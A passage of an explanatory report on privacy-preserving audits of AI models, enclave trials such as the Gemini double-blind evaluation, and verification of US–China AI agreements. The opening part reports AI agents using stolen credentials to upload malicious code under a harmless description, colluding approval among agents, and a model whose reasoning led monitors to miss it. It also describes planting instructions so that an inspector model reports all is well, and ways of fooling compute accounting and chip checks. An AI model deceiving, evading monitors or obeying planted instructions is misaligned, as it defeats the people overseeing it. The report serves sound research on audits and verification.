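METR's experience also shows how unreliable AI analysts can be. METR mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. One Sol analyst overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the analyst did not make clear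 that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the plan.

METR found no evidence that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. People could at least check some of Sol's work against the transcripts. If an inspector in a sealed enclave released only a verdict, nobody outside could check the inspector's work that way.

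A model under investigation can also mislead an inspector without planning to. Anthropic tested whether one set of its monitors, which review a model's reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. The monitors missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that its surroundings were simulated. An inspector might do better if it first judged the actions without seeing the explanations. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

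A developer could deliberately mislead the inspector, for example by planting instructions in its documents to report that all is well. This makes it hard to choose an inspector that both sides trust. The auditor will not want the developer's model, and the developer may suspect that the auditor's model has hidden instructions. They could agree on a public model, whose weights both can examine, and use attestation to confirm that the enclave is running it. But the developer could then use an identical copy to search for wording that reliably produces a pass, using the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues recommend to auditors.

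To make this harder, the parties could agree on several inspectors and pick one at random after the developer has committed to its files. This would give only partial protection, because text that fools one model often fools others. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on open models.

The parties also need to know how often the inspector is wrong. They could test it on models with known faults, like those in AuditBench, mixed with ordinary ones. Suppose it catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, it will pass 2 of those and fail the other 8, along with 9 safe ones. More than half of the developers whose models fail will then have good grounds for an appeal. Performance on planted faults may also be a poor guide to how well the inspector does against a developer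 that is trying to hide something.

An appeal requires more than the verdict, so the inspector could write a full explanation that cites specific files and transcripts. The enclave could publish a commitment to this explanation while keeping the text encrypted. If either side objected, a panel that both had accepted in advance could open the cited passages and judge whether they supported the conclusion. The panel could also have a different inspector examine the same committed files. The parties would have to keep encrypted copies of the evidence until the appeal period ended, which would give a thief longer to steal them.

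## What trials of privacy-preserving audits have shown

Few organisations have tried these methods on their own confidential material. The three main trials all used PySyft, free software from OpenMined that runs approved code on material the code's author cannot see. In the first, which ended in 2023, outside researchers studied recommendations at two online platforms. In 2024, OpenMined rehearsed a double-blind test with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Google submitted one of its models to such a test in 2026.

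### Recommendation records at LinkedIn and Dailymotion

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. A government report later found that online material had helped to radicalise him. New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, a set of commitments that 55 governments and 18 online services have joined. Among other things, members promised to examine whether algorithms steer people towards violent extremism.

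Outsiders could hardly check that promise, because the evidence sits in company records full of personal data and trade secrets. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, had spent a year trying to arrange a study inside one or more companies. Its *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* describes talks with several of them, often with governments as intermediaries. In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced that they would invest in new tools for this purpose, which OpenMined would build (Hearn, 2022, *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes*).

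When the first phase ended on 11 November 2023, OpenMined had installed PySyft at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and at Dailymotion, a French video site, but not at Twitter. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, names Twitter as an original partner but doesn't explain why nobody studied its data. Elon Musk bought Twitter five weeks after the project was announced, and the new management may have lost interest, though this is a guess based on the dates. OpenMined still thanks Twitter for early funding and support. Twitter's absence weakened the project because people had watched the attack video there, while a professional network like LinkedIn is an odd place to look for violent extremism.

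Four outside researchers sent their code to the companies, whose servers ran it on logs of how users had interacted with the recommendation systems. One researcher began with basic statistics on both platforms, which the others could build on. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* adds that the researchers were free from legal liability because they never saw the raw records.

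Researchers looked at how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries and how different Dailymotion algorithms handled suggestive content. They also found that LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of recommendations. On average, a video in that group got 27 times as many recommendations as one outside it.

Differential privacy did not stop the researchers from finding this fact about two private systems, but the finding is not evidence about extremism. Dailymotion's figure could mean that its algorithm favours a few videos or that most viewers want the same ones, and a log of recommendations cannot show how the videos affected viewers. The researchers' proposals for further work include following content across platforms and adding other data to measure real-world effects.

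The trials protected the companies' data but not the researchers' questions, because the companies could read the researchers' code. The researchers had to trust that the companies' records were complete and that their servers had run the code as written. If LinkedIn had left a week of unfavorable data out of its 70 million rows, differential privacy would have protected the remaining rows just as well, and nobody outside the company would have known.

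Even the protection for users is hard to judge. The case study says that information about individuals "could not be leaked", but whether that holds depends on the size of the privacy budgets. OpenDP, whose software the researchers used at LinkedIn, doesn't report it.

The first phase took just under 14 months from announcement to finish, including the time to build the software. The case study still warns that nobody should try PySyft on private data without OpenMined's help, yet it also concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property "are no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight of AI. Trials with two platforms and four researchers can't support a claim that broad, but they make it harder for a company to argue that it can't answer statistical questions about its users without handing over their records.

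### The 2024 rehearsal

The Christchurch project kept one side's data secret. Trask and colleagues next wanted to know whether two organisations that each had information to protect could agree on a computation and run it together. They rehearsed this without real secrets, using GPT-2, a model OpenAI released publicly in 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the UK institute's questions.

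Each organisation set up its own server. Both servers had to connect to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that combined an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100, so both organisations had to approve changes to firewall rules. They then approved and ran the test, and both could read a shared log of everything that happened.

It took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test and get the result back, with everyone on the same call. Computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, so people accounted for about 96% of the total. The human share might shrink in a bigger test, because reviewing the same code takes as long for five questions as for 5,000.

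A real audit would probably take much longer to approve. The 28 minutes exclude installation and any permissions each organisation needed beforehand. Trask and colleagues list the time spent gathering those permissions as one of their measures but give no figure for it. The people on the call also knew that a mistake would expose nothing, whereas a company has good reason to review code more slowly when it will access the company's most valuable model.

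The participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Such a symbol would help, but a padlock doesn't show that the website is trustworthy, and an auditor would still need to know who did the checks behind the symbol. In this pilot, Microsoft and Nvidia ran the services that checked the enclave. Trask and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, but the parties then have to trust whoever does.

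The pilot left the model's architecture visible, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would not be for a secret model. Trask and colleagues also expected new leaks when a test runs across many chips, because the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how the model works. They published no score for GPT-2, and five questions would have been too few to show much about its knowledge of biology.

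OpenMined later acknowledged that the rehearsal had missed the central milestone, because neither organisation had protected anything confidential. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper on outside audits of leading AI companies, could still cite only enclave tests of a small language model. It said the method needed to become significantly more efficient before anyone relied on it for frontier systems.

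### The Gemini evaluation

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced Google DeepMind's part in the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary model. AVERI ran the first evaluation and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second. Trask and colleagues describe both in a technical report signed by staff of all five organisations, including AVERI and MLCommons.

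Both tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the partners call "frontier-class", a generous description. "Flash Lite" is Google's name for its small, cheap models, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of this one to 17 June 2025, more than 14 months before the announcement. Google had released a newer generation by then. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives 19 May 2026 as that model's release date. Still, the older model's weights were secret, unlike GPT-2's, although Google had less to lose than it would have had with its best model.

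The questions were also real secrets. AVERI's came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had ever processed, and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The firms that supplied them had worked under strict confidentiality terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards, which included AVERI representatives. The Singapore institute's prompts were meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

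The published result is that the procedure worked from start to finish. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but the report doesn't include scores, the number of prompts or the dates of the tests. It mentions version 1.0 of the AILuminate benchmark in one passage and version 1.4 in another.

That may be enough for a trial of the method, and few people need a safety score for an ageing model. According to MLCommons, even a good score on its AILuminate benchmark would have shown only that the test found no critical weakness. But scores could have helped outsiders check the method. For example, AVERI could have run AILuminate's practice prompts both in the enclave and through Google's public API. Similar failure rates would have suggested that the enclave contained the model customers use, while a large gap would have needed an explanation.

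The report also gives no total time. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, not computing, now hold such evaluations back. That fits the 28 minutes in 2024, but they don't say how many weeks the lawyers needed. Their figure for the enclave's slowdown, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, not the Gemini tests. Independent measurements are close to it, so it is probably about right.

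*Frontier AI Auditing* discusses a different size of model than they do, which is why it seems to disagree with them about the bottleneck. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of those chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters with encrypted connections. Asad and Grunseid's speed tests suggest that protected chips can share a large model without much delay, but nobody has yet reported a double-blind audit on such a cluster. A way to mask the model's architecture was listed as unfinished work in 2024 and again in 2026.

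Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could make it safer to test models for hacking skills, because if a model tampered with its own sandbox, the software's fingerprint would stop matching and the machine would halt. None of the trials tested this. The enclave they describe fingerprints each layer of software as it loads, so it might not detect a change that a model made in memory afterwards.

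### What the software enforced

In each trial, technology enforced some of the five components, and the parties relied on trust or agreement for the rest:

| Component | LinkedIn and Dailymotion, 2022–23 | Rehearsal, 2024 | Gemini, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Companies processed their own data and could read the queries | Enclave, holding public material | Enclave, with some code nobody outside had inspected |
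| Output privacy | Differential privacy | People reviewed the code and its output rules | Agreement: AVERI received the replies |
| Input verification | Trust in the companies | No check described | Trust that Google had loaded the model it sells |
| Output verification | Trust in the companies | Attestation, through Microsoft and Nvidia | Attestation, through Google; trust in AVERI's grading |
| Flow governance | Software; the data's owner decided | Software; both sides had to approve | Software; both sides had to approve |

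Input verification is the weakest part of the trial. Trask and colleagues explain in detail how each side can check the enclave's software, but they describe no test of whether the model weights inside it were the ones Google uses to serve its customers.

Google's partners also had to accept gaps in the attestation. Some code was uninspected, Google had a part in verifying the enclave, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Normally an auditor can build a program from its published source code and compare the fingerprint with the one the enclave reports. Here each build included private signing keys, so an outsider's copy would not match. Google publishes the expected fingerprints and the source code, and outsiders have validated its build process. These measures help, but Trask and colleagues write that without reproducible builds, a user can see that an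 enclave is running some fixed software "but not which software".

The set-up does not fully guarantee Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Google would probably have had to deceive its partners to see them. That is still a big improvement on an API, where the prompts can leak by accident.

Completing an evaluation doesn't show that nothing leaked, because the test would look the same to AVERI even if somebody had copied the questions. None of the partners reports hiring anyone to attack the system. To check for leaks, an auditor could plant a few invented facts in the prompts, such as the name of a nonexistent poison, and ask later Gemini models about them. This would detect training on the prompts, but not an employee reading them.

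The general design has the enclave release only overall scores, but AVERI decrypted Gemini's outputs and had its own staff judge them. Google lost little by this, since any API customer can read Gemini's replies. AVERI's staff could also look for unusual failures that an automatic grader misses. The public, however, cannot see these replies and would have to trust AVERI's judgement of them.

Google DeepMind's claim to be first is also limited to "a proprietary, frontier class AI model". MLCommons already had a platform, MedPerf, for testing medical AI on data that stays with the hospitals, and it had evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google Cloud service. Because those tests protected real patients' scans, they are arguably as good a precedent for the Gemini evaluation as the 2024 rehearsal.

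### The NIST agreement

On 27 March 2026, five months before Google's announcement, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a research agreement between its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use PySyft and its successors to evaluate AI when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST wants to use what it learns to develop voluntary standards and advice, such as how to measure whether AI makes workers more productive.

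The announcement contains plans but no results, and it doesn't name a developer, set a deadline or give a budget. OpenMined's August list of its partnerships includes the US Census Bureau but not NIST, so there was probably little to report by then. The work on productivity could be the most useful, because it would need records from real workplaces, which companies guard more closely than benchmark questions. NIST also has no model to sell, and if its staff published how long an evaluation took and where it went wrong, that would fill some of the gaps in the Gemini report.

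### How far to trust the accounts

Most public accounts of these trials come from OpenMined or its partners. The case study on the British government's website invites readers to "contact us via Slack", so OpenMined evidently wrote it. Paris Peace Forum's *A Technical Solution for Algo-Transparency* (2025) lists OpenMined as the organisation behind the project it describes, and calls the Christchurch system the first of its kind. GPAI is independent of OpenMined, but its account confirms what the partners announced in 2022, not what the researchers later achieved.

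The technical reports are no more independent. OpenMined employed 28 of the 33 people who signed the account of the 2024 rehearsal. Of the 30 who signed the Gemini report, 23 work for OpenMined or for Google, whose model was being tested, and the first author is listed at both. Early supporters of PySyft included Google, Microsoft and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Beers and Toner wrote their study of these deployments.

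AVERI was the outside auditor in the Gemini trial, but it wants this kind of audit to succeed. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that its pilot projects aim to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", meaning to show that something can be done at all. The Gemini evaluation fits that description well.

The accounts may still be accurate. They describe many of the weaknesses above, and nobody else was in a position to write most of them. But people who build a tool are more likely to report that it ran than to look hard for ways to break it. The table separates what the trials have shown from what they have not settled.

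| Question | Answer so far | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders learn facts from company records without receiving them? | Yes, at two platforms | OpenMined and OpenDP, both makers of the software |
| Can a secret model and secret questions meet in one enclave? | Yes, with a small, older model on one chip | Joint report by Trask and colleagues, including the developer and the auditors |
| How long does approval take? | 28 minutes with public material; unknown with real secrets | Trask and colleagues, mostly OpenMined staff |
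| Did the protections withstand an attack? | Not shown | No reported attempt |
| Was the tested Gemini model the one customers use? | Not shown | No check described |
| Do double-blind scores match those from ordinary tests? | Not shown | No published scores |
| Does the method work for the largest models or for long agent tasks? | Not shown | Both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the joint report call for more work on scale |
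| Can organisations run such an audit without OpenMined's help? | Not shown | OpenMined took part in all three trials |

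## Use in audit regimes and international agreements

When Google and AVERI tested Gemini, they had a contract, courts that could enforce it, and hardware both were willing to rely on. Rival governments that want to check each other's models have little of this.

### A set test for two states

Suppose two states, North and South, agree that neither will let anyone serve a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations until it has passed a fixed test. The test has 2,000 questions about making biological weapons, and a model passes if it gives dangerous help on at most ten of them. North wants to release a new model, N1.

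Both sides first need to know whether the rule applies. If a chip sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a plausible figure for an H100, training up to the threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3,000 chips running for 96 days. If North admits that N1 is above the threshold, it doesn't have to prove anything about the training. Only a developer that claims an exemption has to supply evidence. It could save a copy of the weights every hour, and checkers could pick 40 of those hours at random, repeat the training and see whether they reach nearly the same weights. If a tenth of the hours were falsified, the checkers would have a 98.5% chance of catching at least one. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), lists detecting code and data designed to fool such reruns as an unsolved problem.

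North admits that N1 is above the threshold, so the test goes ahead:

| Component | What it must deliver | Possible tool | What still needs inspectors or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | North cannot read the questions, and South cannot copy the weights | Secure enclave | Guards from both states at the building |
| Output privacy | South learns whether N1 passed and little else | A program that releases one bit | Rules on who hears about a fail |
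| Input verification | N1 is the model North will serve, and the questions are the agreed ones | Commitments to the model, its filters and the questions | Unannounced visits to the servers |
| Output verification | The agreed program produced the result | Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | Experts to settle disputes about grading |
| Flow governance | Neither state can change the test alone | Shared signing keys | A dispute panel, and national laws that bind companies |

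North and South would find it hard to agree on the test questions. South could write a test that almost any model would fail, which would keep N1 off the market. South cannot let North read the questions to check for this, because North could then train N1 to refuse exactly those. The two states could instead try the test on models they both know. An open model that both consider harmless should pass, and a copy of it deliberately trained to give dangerous help should fail.

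The result is only one bit, but South could also learn from the number of tests. If North submitted four models in a month, South would know how fast North is working. North could hide its pace by submitting one sealed model every month and resending an old one when it has nothing new. Each commitment includes a fresh random number, so South could not tell an old model from a new one.

Questions about weapons usually need written answers, and proving that a particular model wrote an answer takes a lot of computation. The states would therefore probably run the test in an enclave and use zero-knowledge proofs only for spot checks. South's officials could then buy answers from N1 like any other customer and ask for evidence that the tested model had produced them.

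If N1 passes, both states sign a certificate for it that lasts a month. To protect its own companies, South might refuse to sign, so the enclave should issue the certificate automatically. Some designs would also prevent chips from running a model without a certificate. Baker and colleagues advise caution with mechanisms that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

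The rule covers only serving, so North could still keep a model that failed and use it in its own laboratories. The treaty would have to say whether 10,000 civil servants count as customers. It would also need a way to lower the threshold, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation required fell by two thirds every year, matching a model at today's threshold would take only a ninth as much in two years.

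The test might also be a poor measure of danger. In their overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart say that countries may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems, even with secure hardware, because the science of evaluation is so young.

### Models that nobody declared

Suppose N1 passes, but North has also secretly trained a second model, N2. All the commitments, proofs and attestations for N1 are still valid. Cryptography can show that every model on a list passed the test, but no calculation on the list can show that the list is complete, a limit called the **completeness gap**.

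Baker and colleagues divide the problem in two. North could train N2 in a data centre that South knows about, or in one that it doesn't.

For known data centres, inspectors can use *compute accounting*, which compares the work a site declares with the work its chips could have done. A site with 20,000 chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 95% of them, 720,000 are unexplained, and North would need almost ten months of such gaps to train a model up to the threshold. That accuracy might be good enough for one site, but with the same gap at ten sites, North could reach the threshold in a month. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers are getting better at spreading training across many places, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

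North could also falsify the accounts by running an efficient program, declaring a much slower one that gives the same results, and spending the time saved on N2. Checkers who reran the declared program would find that it took as long as North had said. To catch this, they would need to know how fast the work could have been done and how much power it should have used. Baker and colleagues count both among the open problems.

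An alternative is to make training impractical at sites that only need to answer customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group that writes 100,000 tokens a second has to send out only about 400 kilobytes a second. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights. For a model with 400 billion weights, one full update is about 800 gigabytes, which would take 23 days to send at 400 kilobytes a second. Compressing the updates a thousandfold would cut this to about half an hour, so the limit would need a wide safety margin. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code, which is the method's main advantage.

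To detect hidden data centres, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because few companies make advanced AI chips and a secret site may be hard to spot. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, count them again at the data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there.

Chips could also report their own location. A signal travels at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. The chip signs its answer with a private key to show that it is the one replying. If North extracted that key, it could move the chip and leave a small device behind to answer in its place.

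People may notice violations that instruments miss. If 200 people know about N2 and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 18% if 20 people know. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful where the authorities punish whoever talks. Baker and colleagues therefore discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments. They also mention satellite images and public information as weaker supplements.

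### What the main proposals rely on

Baker and colleagues, who drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, propose six layers of verification. Three of them use some form of confidential computation, and the other three depend on people:

| Layer | How it keeps secrets while checking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their activity, and a program analyses the logs confidentially | One side may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
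| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | A secure cluster reruns samples of the declared work, and the sensors check the total | The cluster and many of the methods do not exist yet |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report a narrow set of violations in private | A small, loyal group may keep silent |
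| Interviews with staff | Questions stay within an agreed scope | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state keeps its own sources secret | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The hope is that each of the six layers, once fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the first three until researchers make substantial progress, but that governments could start on the other three with fairly little preparation.

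Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technology isn't ready, but they are more optimistic about acting soon. Where an enclave is too weak, they would let inspectors into the data centre, and they think many agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice if governments want them badly enough. They also call whistleblowing and interviews likely to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective either is. The disagreement matters because these are the methods states could use first.

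Both reports propose using hardware, though in different ways. Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Scher and Thiergart focus more on a separate secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. This processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips that chip communicates with. They think one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips.

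Neither report relies much on zero-knowledge proofs. Scher and Thiergart write of checking chips in a "zero-knowledge manner", but they use the phrase broadly to mean that sensitive information does not leak, and their example is the secure processor. Both reports came out well before FlashProve. A similar report written today might give proofs a larger role in checking a deployed model's answers, though still not in checking how a large model was trained.

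*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes an approach that combines cryptographic records, hardware and protection for whistleblowers, and warns that developers' own reports cannot replace outside checks.

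How much confidential computation an agreement needs also depends on what it restricts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI. It would limit the scale of training and verify the limits largely by tracking chips. Inspectors checking only that nobody is running a huge training job need to learn less about the models than inspectors who have to test them. But the draft would also restrict dangerous research, and inspectors would learn little from counting chips about what researchers are doing with a few of them.

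The newest of these proposals, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, has authors from both countries and was published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat the three as complementary. They say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing, and they ask how the two countries could develop them in a way that both would trust. The earlier reports concentrate on whether a device would work, but a working American device may still be useless if no Chinese official trusts it.

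### When neither side trusts the other's tools

Inspectors can trust an attestation only as much as they trust the company that signs it. In the Gemini evaluation, that company was American. Chinese inspectors might suspect that a secret court order had forced an American company to sign a false statement, and American inspectors would have the same worry about a Chinese chip.

This makes zero-knowledge proofs more attractive than the computation they require would suggest. North can produce a proof with its own software on its own chips, and South can check it with software that South's engineers wrote. A rigged chip in North cannot make a false claim pass that check. But the proof would not hide the test questions from North, so South would need new questions for every test.

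The two sides would still have to agree on which hash functions to use. The US National Security Agency designed SHA-256, the function behind many commitments, and China has its own standard, SM3. North could publish two commitments to N1, one made with each function. To swap the model later, it would have to break both. But using both puts secrecy at more risk, since a flaw in either function might reveal something about N1.

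Multi-party computation also lets each state use its own machines. It is far too slow for running a large model, but it could help with the completeness gap. Suppose South's spies have seen the serial numbers of 40 chips in North. South wants to know whether all 40 are in North's official register of three million chips, but asking about them openly could expose the spies, and North doesn't want to hand over the register. The two states could compare their lists under a protocol in which South learns which of its 40 numbers are missing and North learns nothing. Comparing numbers takes much less computation than running a model, and inspectors could follow up on any missing number. The protocol needs safeguards, such as requiring North to commit to a fixed version of the register and capping South's queries. Without the cap, South could copy the register by guessing serial numbers.

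To run the test, the states could build a small cluster that they both guard. They could buy 1,000 chips, choose 60 at random and take them apart. If 5% of the batch had hidden changes, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one changed chip. This works only if the engineers can recognise a changed chip, and Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its published design as an open challenge. Older, simpler chips should be easier to examine. They would make the test slower, but this hardly matters for a monthly test.

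Inspectors can check a data centre without trusting its chips, but the host has to trust the inspectors, who may notice how the site is laid out or who works there. Nuclear warhead verification has the same difficulty, since an inspector has to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak sensitive information and concentrate power in whoever runs the system. The newsletter amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that verification technologies can let both countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. They would probably need both cryptography, to limit what inspectors have to see, and inspectors, to look for what the host didn't disclose.

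### The talks between Washington and Beijing

No agreement between the United States and China yet contains a claim that such tools could check. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the AI dialogue from the presidents' summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while the United States at first issued no matching statement. Asia Society expects distrust over access and verification, and each side's fear that the other will gain an advantage, to complicate the talks.

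Pressure for verification has come mostly from outside the US and Chinese governments. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Dong, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, made a similar appeal in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) after British testers reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions.

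Official signals have been mixed. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by early October President Trump was turning down such calls, despite progress at another summit with President Xi.

Even if the talks produced a general promise, such as keeping AI under human control, inspectors could not test it. Somebody would first have to turn it into a measurable requirement, for example that a named group of people can shut down any model above a certain size within an hour. Shih and colleagues devote part of their paper to this step, which has to come before any choice between enclaves and inspectors. The rule for North and South was easy to analyse because it already had a threshold, a test and a pass mark.

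### The White House accord

American companies have made a more specific promise at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

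1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

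The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight to succeed.

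Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are standards to audit against. The reported dates do not include a deadline for finishing the audits.

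The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a firm could help design a company's controls, agree to a narrow review of them and then issue a favourable report. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may do this work. The objection is still sound, because neither Mascellino nor Rugaber and colleagues report any definition of independence in the accord, and its single page of text has little room for one.

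*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more detailed standard. It grades audits by how much assurance they give, with the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal. It also calls for oversight of the auditors. If the companies stated which level of audit they were buying, readers would know whether a clean report meant a brief review or a thorough investigation.

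Structured transparency could supply only part of what the accord calls for. A double-blind test could measure how well a filter blocks dangerous requests, but an auditor would need documents and interviews to find out whether managers ignored a warning. The completeness gap also exists here, because a company could leave an internal model out of the audit. But a government that turned the accord into law could demand records from companies at home and punish them for lying, while South could never do either to a company in North.

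It is also unclear who will read the results. The external auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Similarly, MINT Research reports that Google received a confidential account of the findings from AVERI's test of Gemini.

The US government's own evaluations more closely resemble the set test for North and South. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements that allow CAISI, the US centre that signed the research deal with OpenMined, to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. However, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the administration would share its framework for vetting new models only with selected companies. Secret questions make a test harder to cheat, but keeping the framework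 secret as well would be a serious obstacle to any agreement with China, since South could hardly agree to a test without knowing what it measures or what counts as a pass.

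## Do these technologies end the trade-off between oversight and secrecy?

OpenMined's case study of the Christchurch trials suggests that companies no longer have to choose between outside oversight and keeping their secrets. The strong form of this claim is that the trade-off disappears, because outsiders can learn everything they need to oversee an AI system without its developer revealing anything else. A weaker claim is that outsiders can learn more than before for the same loss of secrecy.

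In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs* (2020), Trask and colleagues claimed that these technologies could ease the trade-off, not end it as the title might suggest. They wrote of "an opportunity to expand the Pareto frontier", the economists' term for the best available compromises, where nobody can get more of one thing without giving up some of another. They expected no single technology to solve every problem, and warned that some could improve privacy while making people less accountable.

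A simple graph shows the difference. Suppose a model has ten hidden faults and its developer has ten confidential files about it. The horizontal axis shows how many files the auditor reads, and the vertical axis shows how many faults the auditor finds. The numbers below are invented, and each of the last three columns is one line on the graph:

| Files the auditor reads | Faults found with ordinary methods | Faults found with privacy tools | Faults found if the strong claim is true |
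|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With ordinary methods, the line rises from 2 faults found when overseers have the least access to the files to 9 when they have the most. Privacy tools raise the lower figure to 5, but overseers still find more faults with more access, because some faults are visible only to people who read the files. The claim that these tools end the trade-off would be true only if overseers found 9 faults at every level of access.

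A better trade-off between oversight and secrecy does not guarantee more oversight. If an auditor used to find five faults when a developer showed it three files, the developer could now show it none and the auditor would still find five, so the whole benefit would be extra secrecy.

Some companies could probably reveal more with almost no downside. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that the norms for publishing information about AI models are still immature, so there is room to improve either transparency or the values that compete with it without immediately sacrificing the other. For example, a developer can usually describe a risk in general terms without harming security, especially if other models have already shown the same risk.

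The strong claim depends on four premises:

1. The parties agree on the question.
2. The answer reveals only what they agreed to reveal.
3. They can verify the computation at a bearable cost.
4. The answer is enough to act on.

### Who chooses the question

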